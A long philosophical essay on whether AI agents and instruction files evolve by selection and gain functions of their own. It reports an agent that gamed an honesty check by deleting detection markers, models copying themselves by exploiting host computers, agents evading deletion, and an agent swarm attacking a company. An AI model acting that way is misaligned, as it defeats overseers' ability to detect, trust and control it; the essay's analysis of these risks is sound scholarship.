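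Q-learning, a common method of reinforcement learning, keeps an estimate of the total reward that follows each action. Suppose that action A gives no immediate reward but leads to a position where the system estimates a future reward of 10, while action B gives a reward of 3 and ends the game. The system's current estimate for A is 4, and it discounts future rewards by multiplying them by 0.9. After taking action A, it calculates 0 + (0.9 × 10) − 4 = 5. The result is positive, so it raises its estimate for A, which approaches 9 over many games. The system comes to choose A over B because of what A leads to. Butlin concludes that the system pursues a goal, since it produces outputs for what they contribute over a whole episode.

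On this account, a language model that has only learned to predict text has no goals, because its predictions during training do not change what it reads next. But if the model is then trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps, such as finding and fixing a bug in a program, its early actions affect what it sees later, and the reward can depend on the whole sequence of actions. An agent built on such a model would seem to meet Butlin's conditions. It would keep its goals after training ended, because its behaviour would still result from the right kind of learning. A second model trained by supervised learning to imitate the first could behave in the same way yet have no goals.

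Learning may therefore create functions and goals without any population. But the developer controls this selection by choosing what earns a reward. A population exists when a developer trains several versions of a model and releases the one that performs best, because the versions compete for release. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out that people control this stage too. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself that competed with other models.

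### Evolutionary search

Engineers have run evolutionary searches on computers since the 1960s. In a genetic algorithm, a program generates a set of possible solutions, scores them, copies the best with some changes and repeats the cycle. Boudry notes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that AI developers now use similar cycles to improve both models and the instructions people give them.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues described in 2025, applies this approach to whole agents. Each agent is a program that uses a language model to solve coding tasks. The language model stays the same throughout, so the only thing that varies is the code around it. The machine keeps an archive of agents and repeats these steps:

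1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have had few offspring.
2. The parent's record of failed tasks guides a change to its own code, which produces a new agent.
3. The new agent attempts a set of coding tasks.
4. If the new agent works and can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score.

The tasks come from SWE-bench, a set of real faults in open-source software, and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. In a separate run on Polyglot, the score rose from 14% to 30.7%.

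Agents stay in the archive for the whole run, and even a weak one can become a parent, so selection consists entirely of differences in how often the machine copies each agent. The archive also seems to matter to the results, because scores improved much less when Zhang's group removed it and had the machine always modify the latest version.

This comes close to meeting Millikan's definition. The new agents gained better tools for viewing and editing files. Suppose one such tool raised the scores of the agents that had it, and the machine therefore copied them more often than agents without it. The tool's code in a later agent would then have ancestors that did something useful and rivals that did it less well, and it would be there partly because of that difference. The tool is a candidate for having a function, even though an agent wrote it rather than a person.

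Agents may meet a benchmark in ways people did not intend. Zhang's group also tried to use the machine to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a high score by removing the markers that the researchers' program needed to detect the false claims. This was breeder selection, because the researchers had set the criterion and controlled the copying. But the criterion rewarded a lack of detected false claims, which an agent could achieve without being honest.

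### Copying by users and firms

Most people who use agents choose and modify them without running evolutionary searches. They keep an agent that works, copy its instruction file for another task, borrow a paragraph from someone else's file, or switch to a cheaper model. Firms do the same on a larger scale when they make one agent the standard for a department and retire the others.

Boudry and Friederich argue that markets can meet Lewontin's conditions. Products vary, most descend from earlier products, and customers' choices determine which product lines continue. The traits this selection favours depend on what customers want. Airlines have become much safer despite strong competition, partly because passengers care about safety. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

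Charles Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder tries to change a breed, from unconscious selection, in which the breeder changes it without intending to. Someone who breeds only from his best dogs, simply because he wants good dogs, will change the breed over time. Much copying of instruction files is probably unconscious selection of this kind. A user who copies a file because the agent has been reliable may not know which sentence made it reliable, and also copies sentences that made no difference, such as a cheerful greeting.

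People almost certainly copy some agents more than others, but general arguments about markets cannot show how strongly they favour particular traits. Download counts for a shared template would be limited evidence, because they mix copies that people edit and pass on with copies that they try once and forget. A template may also get more downloads because it is already at the top of a list. To show selection for a line in a file, someone would need a record of which files descend from which and an experiment like the one with the greeting and the offer.

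### Agents that copy themselves

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that five leading models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating on their own, though they succeeded at many of the steps involved. Later work suggests greater ability. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) cites one study in which AI systems replicated themselves without an explicit prompt to do so, and another in which models made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in their host computers.

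Selection requires variation, so exact copying is not enough. Boudry and Friederich consider most computer viruses a marginal case of natural selection for this reason. But an agent that can copy its files can usually edit them as well. If later copies inherit the edits, and the edits affect how many further copies the agent's descendants make, selection can act on the population without a breeder.

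Tierra, a system that the ecologist Thomas Ray created around 1990, is a clear example of uncontrolled selection in software. Ray put a small self-copying program into a simulated computer, where its descendants varied and competed for memory and processing time, but he set them no task. Shorter programs soon evolved that could not copy themselves and instead used their neighbours' copying instructions.

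### How Darwinian is AI evolution?

Tierra and a company choosing among five versions of a model both satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but they are very different. Godfrey-Smith's *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) offers a way to compare them. It describes a space in which each dimension is a feature that an evolving population can have to a greater or lesser degree. Populations in one region are paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution, and those further away are marginal cases. The dimensions include how faithfully parents pass on their traits, how much success depends on an individual's own characteristics rather than luck, and how smooth the fitness landscape is, meaning whether small changes in traits usually have small effects on fitness.

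Instruction files do well on copying accuracy. A computer almost never miscopies a page of text, while a cell copying its DNA gets about one letter in 100,000 wrong before repair. The files do worse on smoothness, since deleting the word "not" can reverse an agent's behaviour. The role of luck in which files spread varies, and it can be large when a popular web page happens to feature one.

Boudry and Friederich add two dimensions that they consider important for AI. The first is how closely descent resembles a tree. In paradigm cases it does, because individuals inherit from one or two parents. But developers borrow ideas from competitors, and users combine paragraphs from several files, so lineages merge. The second and more important dimension is how far intelligent agents direct the process. Aircraft designers understand some aerodynamics and can predict which changes will help, so they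 can skip many of the small steps that evolution would need. People can also direct selection, which Boudry and Friederich think matters more than directing variation.

Boudry and Friederich were responding to Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, who argued in 2023 that AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions and that competition will therefore favour selfish and power-seeking ones. They accept that the conditions can hold but do not think the conclusion follows. Many dog breeds became meek because people killed aggressive dogs or refused to breed from them, while others became aggressive because their breeders wanted aggression. The outcome depends on what breeders want, so domesticated AI systems are not necessarily safe, and an army could breed very dangerous ones.

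They call a population domesticated to the extent that people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated because most of them choose their own mates. A population goes feral when it escapes human control and reproduces on its own. On this definition, one part of an agent can be more domesticated than another. For example, a handful of companies decide which commercial models exist, but nobody controls which instruction files people copy, edit and combine.

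Boudry and Friederich suggest that sufficiently intelligent AI systems might plan their own development and choose which changes to keep. Selection would then be outside human control but still guided by foresight. Daniel Dennett described a similar shift in human culture, from habits that people copy without thinking to institutions that they design. Boudry and Friederich expect blind selection to become less important as intelligence increases.

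### Domesticated or going feral?

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In the abstract, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They think several trends are pushing AI toward open-ended evolution, including evolutionary search for better models and agents that deploy themselves.

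One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which improves its own ability to write code as well as its scores. Boudry replies that its selection pressures still come from benchmarks that people chose, and that none of its agents reproduces in the wild. This description seems right, because an agent that gets better at rewriting itself changes how new variants arise but not who decides which variants leave offspring.

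They object to the comparison with domestication mainly because breeders and AI developers select for different traits. Breeders mostly chose traits such as coat colour or the taste of milk, which did not affect their ability to control the animals. AI developers select for cognitive ability, the trait that lets people control animals. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release about the paper, says that selection for intelligence should make AI systems better at deceiving people and escaping control.

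Boudry answers that chess computers have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. The example shows that ability does not bring a desire to escape. But a chess program cannot affect its own copying, however well it plays, while an agent that can write code and run programs might be able to. A trait that lets an agent evade control could also spread even if the agent has no desire to escape, as parasitism spread in Tierra.

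The two sides disagree most directly about ordinary users. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that when anyone can copy and modify a model or template, many selectors shape its success, and the result "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Developers may select for docility, but downstream platforms may select for whatever keeps people engaged, and criminals may select for the ability to attack. Boudry responds that selection by many people can still be breeding. Countless farmers and dog owners produced the old varieties of crops and dogs without any central plan, which he calls a multi-breeder scenario. He also thinks that a variety of breeders makes it less likely that all AI will evolve in the same direction.

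Both descriptions of users could be correct, because they answer different questions. Boudry asks whether people with purposes make the choices, and Müller and his co-authors ask whether anyone controls the overall result. Suppose a platform promotes its most-used agents, and agents that end every answer with a question get used more. Users choose these agents and the platform's owners want more use, but perhaps nobody chose the closing question for its effect. On the definition used here, this is uncontrolled selection even though people are involved at every step. Whether the resulting purposes are still human purposes is a separate question.

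Boudry published a shorter version of his argument in the same journal in July 2026. In a reply published with it, Müller and his co-authors argue that breeding can go wrong even when people stay in control, because developers can evaluate a complex system only by its behaviour and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, an agent that fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks on average has about a 90% chance of completing a 10,000-task test without a failure. If it then performed a million tasks, it would fail about ten times.

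In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry agrees that developers select systems whose workings they do not fully understand, but points out that breeders did the same for thousands of years before they knew about genes. That history shows that breeding without understanding is possible, but it is less reassuring about rare failures. A breeder who overlooks a fault ends up with a few bad animals, while a company may run the same faulty weights in thousands of places at once.

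They also disagree about deception. Müller and his co-authors say that AI systems already deceive people, which gives the systems leverage that could help them replicate. Boudry thinks that what looks like deception in current language models mostly comes from their ability to continue a story. He says that deception would be an evolved trait only if deceptive agents outcompeted honest ones over many generations, whereas companies retrain models when they find deception. This retraining selects only against the deception that companies notice. Boudry adds that a deployed model has no stake in its own propagation, though this depends on what one takes to be propagating.

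The two sides are closer on whether uncontrolled evolution has begun than their exchange suggests. Müller and colleagues write that AI systems' ability to copy themselves is not yet a result of evolution, but allows a transition to the ecosystem scenario. Boudry thinks some self-replicating systems will probably escape eventually, and he supports a ban on releasing them. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, rather than a single disaster.

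Events in July 2026 bear indirectly on this dispute. In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI (2026) concluded that a swarm of its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay took this as evidence that the boundary between domesticated and feral AI had collapsed. The incident shows that developers can lose control of what their agents do. But for the agents to have gone feral in Boudry and Friederich's sense, they would also have had to reproduce outside human control, and for selection to act on them, some variants would have had to leave more descendants than others.

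### When control is only partial

Price's equation can show how much of a trait's spread comes from selection and how much from deliberate editing. In the earlier example of 1,000 office agents, 400 offer to save their instruction files. As before, agents that make the offer leave 1.5 copies each on average, and the others leave 1.0. This time, some users expect the offer to be useful and add it to a quarter of the copies made from agents without it.

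The 400 carriers leave 600 copies, and editing adds the offer to 150 of the other 600 copies. Carriers now make up 750 of 1,200 agents, or 62.5%, up from 40%. Selection accounts for 10 percentage points of the rise, as before, and the second term of the equation accounts for the other 12.5. For agents without the offer, d is 0.25, so the term is 0.6 × 1.0 × 0.25 / 1.2 = 0.125. More than half of the increase therefore comes from people adding the offer on purpose, which would have happened even if the offer had no effect on copying.

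Editing can also work against selection. Suppose the offer is a nuisance and people delete it from a fraction u of the carriers' copies. When carriers are rare, the average agent leaves about one copy, while each carrier leaves 1.5 × (1 − u) copies that still have the offer. The offer spreads if this number is greater than 1, which means u is less than one third. Otherwise it eventually disappears. If people delete it from a fifth of the copies, it spreads until carriers make up 40% of the population, where, as before, the deletions cancel the gain from selection. A trait can therefore persist even if everyone who notices it removes it, as long as enough copies go unnoticed.

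If agents can reproduce by themselves, deleting whole agents imperfectly favours those that can evade deletion. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare this to antibiotic resistance. Suppose 10 of 1,000 self-copying agents have a trait that helps them hide. A security team deletes 99% of the ordinary agents but only 90% of the hidden ones, and the survivors then multiply at equal rates until there are 1,000 again. The ratio of hidden to ordinary agents rises from 1:99 to 10:99. After a second round it is 100:99, so just over half of the agents can hide. The team deletes about 99% of all agents in the first round but about 98% in the second, because more of them can hide by then.

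Designed variation could make this worse, because an agent that can work out why its predecessors were deleted does not have to wait for a lucky mutation. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's press release mentions this advantage and AI systems' ability to pass on acquired traits. But defenders can also study what went wrong and change their methods on purpose.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios useful but say that regulators need measurable thresholds to apply it. They suggest assessing the whole system around a model, not just the model. Such an assessment could measure quantities like those in these examples. With dated records, a company could work out whether its editing of a particular line was keeping up with the copying.

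## Does selection that no designer controls give agents functions of their own?

A company could tell from dated records that one line in its agents' instruction files was spreading faster than people were deleting it. But the records would not show whether the line had a function, or whether that function came from somebody's intention, because both depend on what made people or programs copy the line.

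Take the offer to save an instruction file for reuse, and suppose that every office agent in some firm now makes it. The sentence behind the offer could have got into all the files in several ways:

1. An engineer writes the sentence into every file because she wants users to keep agents that work well.
2. An engineer runs a tournament. A program writes hundreds of different instruction files, test users try them out, and she copies the ones that the testers reuse most. She never reads the files.
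3. Users copy agents they like, sometimes by accepting the offer. Nobody means the offer to spread.
4. Programs do all the copying. One program accepts every offer to save a file, and another starts a new agent from each saved file.

Today's agents would look the same in all four cases. On selected-effects theory, the sentence's function could still differ from case to case, because a function depends on history.

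### What an engineer's intention can give

A sentence that the engineer has just written has no ancestors, so it cannot have a direct proper function. Under Millikan's theory, it has a derived proper function instead, following a pattern she found in animals.

Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, uses the example of a chameleon that changes colour to match its background. The mechanism in its skin has a relational function, meaning that the right result depends on something else, here whatever the chameleon is sitting on. The mechanism has the function of making the skin green only while the chameleon is on something green. The resulting pattern may be new, with no ancestors, but it still has the function of hiding the chameleon from predators, which it gets from the mechanism that produced it.

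On Roloff's definition, a product has an effect F2 as a derived proper function if and only if:

1. Its producer has both F1 and F2 as proper functions.
2. The producer achieves F2 by first achieving F1.
3. The producer made the product in roughly the way that such producers did when they achieved F1 in the past.

For the chameleon, F1 is making a matching pattern and F2 is hiding the animal.

People's intentions can pass on functions too. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* gives the example of a screwdriver. Its direct function is to turn screws, because that effect explains why people keep making screwdrivers. Someone who picks one up to drive a particular screw also gives it the derived function of driving that screw.

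In the same way, the engineer's intention leads her to write the sentence, and through it to get users to keep good agents, so getting users to keep good agents is the sentence's derived function. She may also want the file to fit on one page, but that is not the sentence's function, because she does not achieve it by writing the sentence. If she words the sentence so badly that the agent offers to delete the file, the sentence still has its function but fails to perform it. "Roughly" in the third condition allows for such failures. Millikan needs to allow for them in beliefs too, since a false belief is still a belief even though something went wrong in producing it.

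Capraru, whose objection Roloff discusses, denies that direct and derived functions are the same kind of thing, because a direct function rests on a history of selection, while a derived one rests on what some other mechanism has just done. Roloff answers that a derived function also rests on a history of selection, the one that gave the producer its function. Hiding the chameleon on a particular leaf is the mechanism's old function, described for that leaf. If Roloff is right, an engineer's sentence and a heart have functions in the same sense, though the sentence's function rests on the history of human minds.

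However, a designer's intention may not be enough. *Doing Things with Things* contains an argument that theorists run into serious problems if they hold that an artifact has whatever function its designer intends. Suppose an engineer writes "never make a mistake" into an instruction file and sincerely expects this to abolish errors. If her intention is sufficient, the sentence has the function of abolishing errors and fails to perform it in every agent anyone will ever build. It seems at least as natural to say that she was wrong about what the sentence was for.

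The connection to evolution is also disputed. Millikan claims that no interesting theoretical line separates biological purposes from intentional ones. *Purposes, Parts, and Persons* (2020) replies that even if intentions and the brain mechanisms behind them have proper functions, it does not follow that intentions have a purpose only because of biology. Whoever is right, nobody can explain what the engineer's sentence is for without citing what she wanted from it, so by the definition used here it has no function of its own.

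### What a tournament can give

Nobody in the tournament wanted the sentence to do anything. Suppose that it appears in a few of the generated files, and that its offer prompts test users to save those files and return to them. The engineer copies the files that testers reuse, and after several rounds every file contains the sentence. It is there now because earlier copies got their files saved and files without it did worse, so it has the direct function of getting its file saved.

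One can state this function without mentioning the engineer, but explaining why saving a file led to more copies requires mentioning her rule of copying whatever testers reuse. That rule was about agents, and she had no intention for the sentence because she did not know it existed. The sentence therefore has a function of its own, even though she controlled every round of selection.

The sentence probably has a derived function as well. The tournament is a tool for finding agents that people will reuse, so it gives the files it picks the function of being reused, and the sentence contributes to that reuse. The two functions match here because the score measured what the engineer wanted.

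They can differ when a score is a poor measure. Roloff discusses a biological example from Garson and David Papineau. When a burst of dopamine signals a reward, an animal's brain normally strengthens the connections that led to it. Nicotine and alcohol raise dopamine directly, so the brain strengthens drug-taking whether or not it is rewarding in the ordinary way. Garson and Papineau say that the strengthened connections acquire the function of getting the drug, and that this function cannot come from the normal learning system. Roloff argues that the connections still have derived functions from the learning system, because the system was not broken and strengthened them in nearly its usual way. Only the source of the dopamine was unusual. He adds that this does not rule out the function that Garson and Papineau describe.

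One agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine got a high score for honesty about tool use by removing the markers that revealed false claims. On Roloff's reasoning, this change to the code still had the derived function of reducing false claims, but it did not perform that function. If the machine had then copied the agent more than its rivals because the markers were missing, the change would also have acquired the direct function of preventing detection.

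### What users and programs can give

When users do the copying, their intentions are involved at every step. A user who accepts the offer intends to save the file, and saving the file is the effect that explains why the sentence spreads. But users do not give the offer its function, just as bees do not give a flower's brightness its function. An explanation of why flowers are bright has to mention what bees are looking for, but the bees are what the brightness acts on, as users are what the offer acts on.

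Users do give the saved file a derived function. Like the person with the screwdriver, each user means to use it for something, such as preparing next month's accounts. A sentence telling the agent to check its figures helps with the accounts, so it shares that function. The offer doesn't help with them, so its only function is the direct one of getting the file saved.

This verdict depends on why users copy the files. If they find it a nuisance to remember which agents have served them well, and keep coming back to agents that remind them, then the reminder explains some of the copying. The offer would then have the function of sparing users the trouble of remembering. That function would still be the agent's own unless people had put the offer there, or chosen it, for that purpose.

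People are least involved in the case where programs do the copying. Suppose that the sentence got into one file by accident, when somebody pasted in a paragraph from another document. The sentence has no function when it first appears. Roloff points out that the same is true of any trait, on Garson's theory as well as Millikan's, unless something that already has a function produced the trait in performing that function. But the program that accepts offers saves the file, the other program starts an agent from it, and the new agent makes the offer again. Files without the sentence leave fewer copies. After some rounds of this, the sentence has the function of getting its file saved, though no person ever intended it to do anything.

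Human purposes can still be the source of a function when no human makes the choice. If the engineer had told an agent to make itself more useful, and the agent had added the offer to its own file, that sentence would have a derived function from the agent, whose own function came from the engineer. An explanation of the sentence's derived function would lead back to her even though no human had thought of the sentence.

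Automatic copying also does not guarantee a function. If the program copied every file in the folder each night, whether or not an agent had made an offer, all the files would leave the same number of copies. There would be no selection, so an accidental sentence would not gain a function no matter how many times the program copied it.

### Two functions in one agent

An engineer's sentence can begin with a derived function and later acquire a direct one, and the two can conflict. Suppose an engineer writes "Offer to save this file if the task went well" because she wants users to keep good agents and drop bad ones. Some months later, a colleague shortening the files cuts the last five words, thinking they make no difference.

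Suppose agents of both kinds complete 60 of every 100 tasks well. Users accept half of the offers that follow a good result and, out of habit, a fifth of those that follow a bad one. The original sentence then leads to 30 saved files per 100 tasks, and the short one leads to 38 because it adds 8 saves after the 40 failures. If each saved file becomes one new agent and the old agents retire, the ratio of short to original sentences grows by a factor of 38/30, or about 1.27, each round. If there is one short sentence for every 99 originals at the start, the short version becomes more common than the original in the twentieth round.

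The short sentence outcompeted the original because it got files saved after failed tasks too, so on Millikan's definition its direct function is to get files saved even after failures. Its derived function is still to help users keep good agents, because the colleague tried and failed to preserve the original meaning. After a failed task, the direct function requires an agent to make the offer and the derived function requires it not to. An agent that happens to stay silent therefore does what the engineer wanted but malfunctions by the standard of its own lineage.

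The engineer might well call the frequent offers a bug, and they are one in the sense that she didn't intend them. But the sentence in the agents isn't broken, because it does what earlier copies did that made it common.

### Sheep and weeds

In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Darwin gave two flocks of Leicester sheep as an example of unconscious selection. Their owners, Mr Buckley and Mr Burgess, had bred them from the same original stock for more than fifty years without mixing in other sheep. The flocks came to look like two different varieties, although neither man had wanted or expected this.

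Unconscious selection usually produces functions that fit what people value. If Buckley kept the sheep with the heaviest fleeces because their wool sold for more, then a heavy fleece had the function of yielding wool, even if he never thought about changing the breed. That function reflected what he valued as much as a planned one would have. The difference between the flocks had no function, because nobody kept a sheep for being unlike the sheep on another farm.

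This fit has a limit, because a breeder cannot choose a trait he has no way of noticing. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters." Users of AI agents mostly notice answers, so an agent whose answers look careful gets its file copied whether or not it checked anything. This makes little difference if careful work and a careful appearance always go together, but otherwise the selection is for the appearance.

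Selection by people can produce results far from what they want. Farmers have long weeded rice paddies by hand, pulling out any plant they can tell is not rice. One form of barnyard grass, a common weed, grows upright like young rice, while its relatives tend to sprawl, and it is hard to tell from the crop until it flowers. Botanists call this Vavilovian mimicry, after the Russian botanist Nikolai Vavilov. The farmers' weeding produced the resemblance, because the plants they overlooked survived to set seed.

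The weed's upright growth meets all three clauses of Millikan's definition. Ancestral upright plants escaped the weeders, they escaped more often than sprawling plants because of how they grew, and this explains why there are so many upright plants in the paddies. The growth therefore has the function of escaping the weeders. People caused all of this selection, and it depended on their intention to remove weeds, since without it there would have been nothing to escape. But their only intention for the weed was to get rid of it. Their eyesight shaped the weed's evolution in the same way that birds' eyesight shapes the evolution of a moth that looks like a dead leaf.

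Something similar could happen to the offer. Suppose a firm decides the offers are a nuisance, and an administrator runs a search that deletes every sentence containing the words "save this file". A few agents say "keep a copy of this setup" instead, which the search misses. If users go on copying those agents, most of the surviving offers will soon use that wording. The offer still has the function of getting files saved, and its wording now also has the function of getting past the search. On Garson's theory, surviving the search could be enough to give the wording that function, while Millikan's theory also requires the wording to have descendants.

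The people whose choices select for such a trait may come to want it. Vavilov thought that rye started as a weed in fields of wheat and barley, and that farmers began growing it on purpose once they found that it did well where wheat failed. An administrator might likewise discover that the reworded offers are useful and start adding them to new files. From then on, the wording would spread partly because she intended it to.

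### Whether many breeders are still breeders

The disagreement between Boudry and the *Evolvable AI* paper depends partly on which of these precedents ordinary users resemble. Müller and colleagues had anticipated the reply that developers domesticate their systems. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they say that selection acts at several stages of a system's life, so even if developers select for docility, platforms, attackers and markets can later bring back the selfish traits that developers removed.

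Boudry grants that this can happen but denies that it is blind selection. Criminals who choose the most dangerous agents are breeding them for a trait the criminals value, and a platform that favours addictive agents resembles a tobacco company that makes its cigarettes as addictive as possible. He argues that the harm in both cases comes from human intentions, such as making a profit, so the purposes of the resulting programs are still human purposes, though bad ones. He compares calling the programs selfish to saying that poodle genes manipulate people by making poodles fluffy, when in fact people just like fluffy dogs.

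Müller and his co-authors offer examples that suggest the opposite. They ask who was controlling whom when people bred sugar beet to contain more sugar, or cannabis to contain more THC. Boudry thinks this restates a familiar worry about addiction in new terms.

On selected-effects theory, Boudry is right about poodles, sugar beet and cigarettes. Sugar beet got sweeter because growers wanted sugar, so its sweetness has the function of providing them with sugar. Saying that the beet controls its growers adds nothing to that explanation. The same is true of an agent that criminals breed to break into computers. Its ability to break in has a direct function that matches what the criminals intended.

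His conclusion does not carry over to every trait that people select, because people can select a trait that serves none of their purposes. The weed's growth served none of the weeders' purposes. When users copy agents for their own work, the offer to save the file is more like the weed than the poodle, except that users are usually indifferent to it rather than hostile.

The platform that promotes its most-used agents is a harder case, and here Boudry has a better argument than the comparison with cigarettes. Nobody chose the closing question that got agents used more, but the platform's ranking program has a relational function, to promote whatever people use most, much as the chameleon's skin has the function of matching whatever is underneath it. If the brain's learning system can pass derived functions to the connections it strengthens, as Roloff holds, then the ranking program can pass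 one to the closing question. That function would be to increase use, and it would come from the platform's owners, so the question would have a derived human purpose that no human had thought of. This argument works only where somebody has set up a mechanism for finding successful traits. It does not cover people who pass files to one another without such a mechanism.

Boudry and Friederich also count songs, beliefs and rituals that people copy without much reflection as cases of relatively blind evolution, and they say that taking the copied item's viewpoint helps to explain earworms, fads and superstitions. This fits uneasily with Boudry's later account of users, since he counts the many, often unconscious, decisions of medieval farmers as breeding. A user who copies a page of instructions without reading all of it could go in either group. Treated like songs, the sentences that the user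 never read are evolving blindly, but Boudry's treatment of crops would make the user the breeder of everything on the page.

Boudry and Friederich's test for domestication, control of reproduction, does not settle this either, because users control the copying of the file without knowing that they are copying the sentence. There is also no agreed definition of domestication. Researchers who study plants and animals were still arguing over one when Spengler and Oliveira (2025) answered critics of two recent attempts at a unified definition in *Response to: Towards a universal definition of 'domestication'*.

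The argument about later stages has a consequence that neither side draws, which is that later selection could remove a trait's function without removing the trait. Suppose that a developer runs a tournament and keeps agents that apologise after a mistake, because the apology leads users to check the result. Later, users stop checking but copy the apologetic agents because they are pleasant to deal with. On Millikan's original definition, which sets no time limit, the apology can have both functions. On Godfrey-Smith's version, only recent selection counts, so the apology eventually loses the function of prompting checks and keeps only that of pleasing users. In their published reply to Boudry, Müller and his co-authors did not return to the point about later stages.

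### From uncontrolled selection to a function of one's own

A lack of designer control over selection does not guarantee that traits have functions of their own. When every file is copied nightly, nobody controls which files spread, yet no functions arise. Even where selection is strong, a trait can spread without gaining a function, as the cheerful greeting does because its authors also happened to write the offer. When an agent adds a sentence to its own file because the engineer asked it to be more useful, the sentence's function comes from her, even if she has long since lost track of the file.

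Agents can also acquire functions of their own when a designer does control selection. The engineer controlled the tournament throughout, yet through it a sentence she had never read came to have the function of getting its file saved.

Who controls the copying is not part of the definition of a proper function. In *Pushmi-pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) summed up a type's proper function as, roughly, what it has been doing that accounts for its continued reproduction. Control can therefore affect a function only by changing what accounts for the reproduction.

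In the earlier population of 1,000 office agents, users did the copying, and the offer spread because it got files saved. Suppose an engineer now does all the copying instead, strictly according to how many people have saved each file. If the offer leads to as many saves as before, carriers again leave 1.5 copies each and the others 1.0, and the carriers' share rises from 40% to 50%. Selection is now controlled, but the offer has the same function, because the same effect explains its spread.

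Then she changes her rule and copies the most accurate agents instead. If the offer doesn't affect accuracy and both groups are equally accurate, each group averages 1.2 copies per agent and the share of carriers stays at 40%, so selection no longer favours the offer. If the carriers also happen to have a sentence telling them to check their figures, and it makes them more accurate, the offer will spread along with that sentence, but the sentence is what acquires the function. The new rule changes the functions because it changes which effects lead to copying.

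Boudry comes close to the same view when he explains where interests come from. He says genes have interests because of a feedback loop in which a gene's effects influence how common it will be in later generations. He denies that deployed language models are in any such loop, and he quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who says that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems. That may be true of the models, but the offer is in such a loop because its future frequency depends on whether users accept it. Boudry's condition does not require that the people in the loop lack purposes of their own.

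An administrator's power to delete lines can also change a function without being used. Suppose she notices the offers spreading among users, finds them harmless and does nothing. If she would have deleted them had they been a nuisance, the sentence that makes the offer is still there partly because it did not bother her. This makes little difference for a harmless offer. But among agents with lines she would delete, only the lines she fails to notice last, and whatever hides them from her can come to have the function of hiding them.

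## Does the function belong to the agent, the copied file or the group?

Suppose an instruction file contains a sentence that makes agents offer to save the file, and programs copy that sentence until every agent in a firm makes the offer. The sentence then has the function of getting its file saved, even if nobody meant it to do anything. But the agent talking to a user gains nothing when the file is saved. It is a single run of a program, which starts when somebody gives it a task and stops when the task is over, whether or not the user accepts the offer.

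The word "agent" can refer to at least three things that could have a function: the running agent, which lasts for one task or perhaps some months; the lineage of files from which people or programs start such runs; and, in some cases, a team of agents that a firm copies or drops as a whole. A claim about purposes can be true of one and false of the others.

### The run and the file

Hearts have functions even though they do not copy one another, and the traits of a running agent can have them too. The sentence in the file was copied because it produced offers, so producing offers is one of its functions. The offer in today's conversation has the function of getting the file saved.

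But different things benefited in the two cases. Animals with good hearts lived longer and left more young, so both the animals and their genes did well. Earlier runs that made the offer lasted no longer than runs that did not, and only their files did better. The offer became common because it helped a line of files.

Some running agents last longer because of what they do. Suppose a firm has ten agents watching stock levels for months at a time, can afford to keep only five, and stops those that seem least useful. An agent that sends its manager a cheerful weekly report may survive while a quieter one that does the same work does not. The agents compete for one budget, so on Garson's theory, though not on Millikan's, the reports could have the direct function of keeping that run going, and the function would belong to that single run.

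A file and a sentence within it do not always share one lineage. For example, a sentence might tell agents to insert it into any other instruction file they edit, while making them slightly worse at their work. While the sentence is rare, a file that contains it leaves 0.9 copies for every copy that an ordinary file leaves. But its agents also write the sentence into an average of 0.2 other files each round, so the number of files with the sentence grows by about 10% a round, even though each file leaves fewer copies because of it. Some stretches of DNA spread similarly, by inserting copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome at some cost to the organism.

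### Two teams of 100 agents

Suppose that some agents share useful findings with their team, which takes time away from their own tasks. There are two teams of 100 agents, one with 80 sharers and the other with 20. Each agent leaves 1 + 2x copies, where x is the fraction of its team that shares, because everyone does better work in a team with more sharers. A sharer leaves 0.5 fewer copies because of the time it gives up.

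In the team with 80 sharers, x is 0.8, so a sharer leaves 2.1 copies and a non-sharer leaves 2.6. In the other team, a sharer leaves 0.9 and a non-sharer leaves 1.4.

| | Sharers before | Others before | Sharers after | Others after | Share of sharers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly sharing team | 80 | 20 | 168 | 52 | 80% to 76% |
| Mostly non-sharing team | 20 | 80 | 18 | 112 | 20% to 14% |
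| Both together | 100 | 100 | 186 | 164 | 50% to 53% |

The proportion of sharers falls within each team but rises overall. This happens because the team made up mostly of sharers grows faster, leaving 220 agents compared with the other team's 130.

Price's equation can separate these two effects. Okasha and Paternotte (2012), in *Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism and Contextual Analysis*, set out the version for populations divided into groups, which Price published in 1972:

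W × change in the share of sharers = Cov(team's average copies, team's share of sharers) + average of the covariances within the teams

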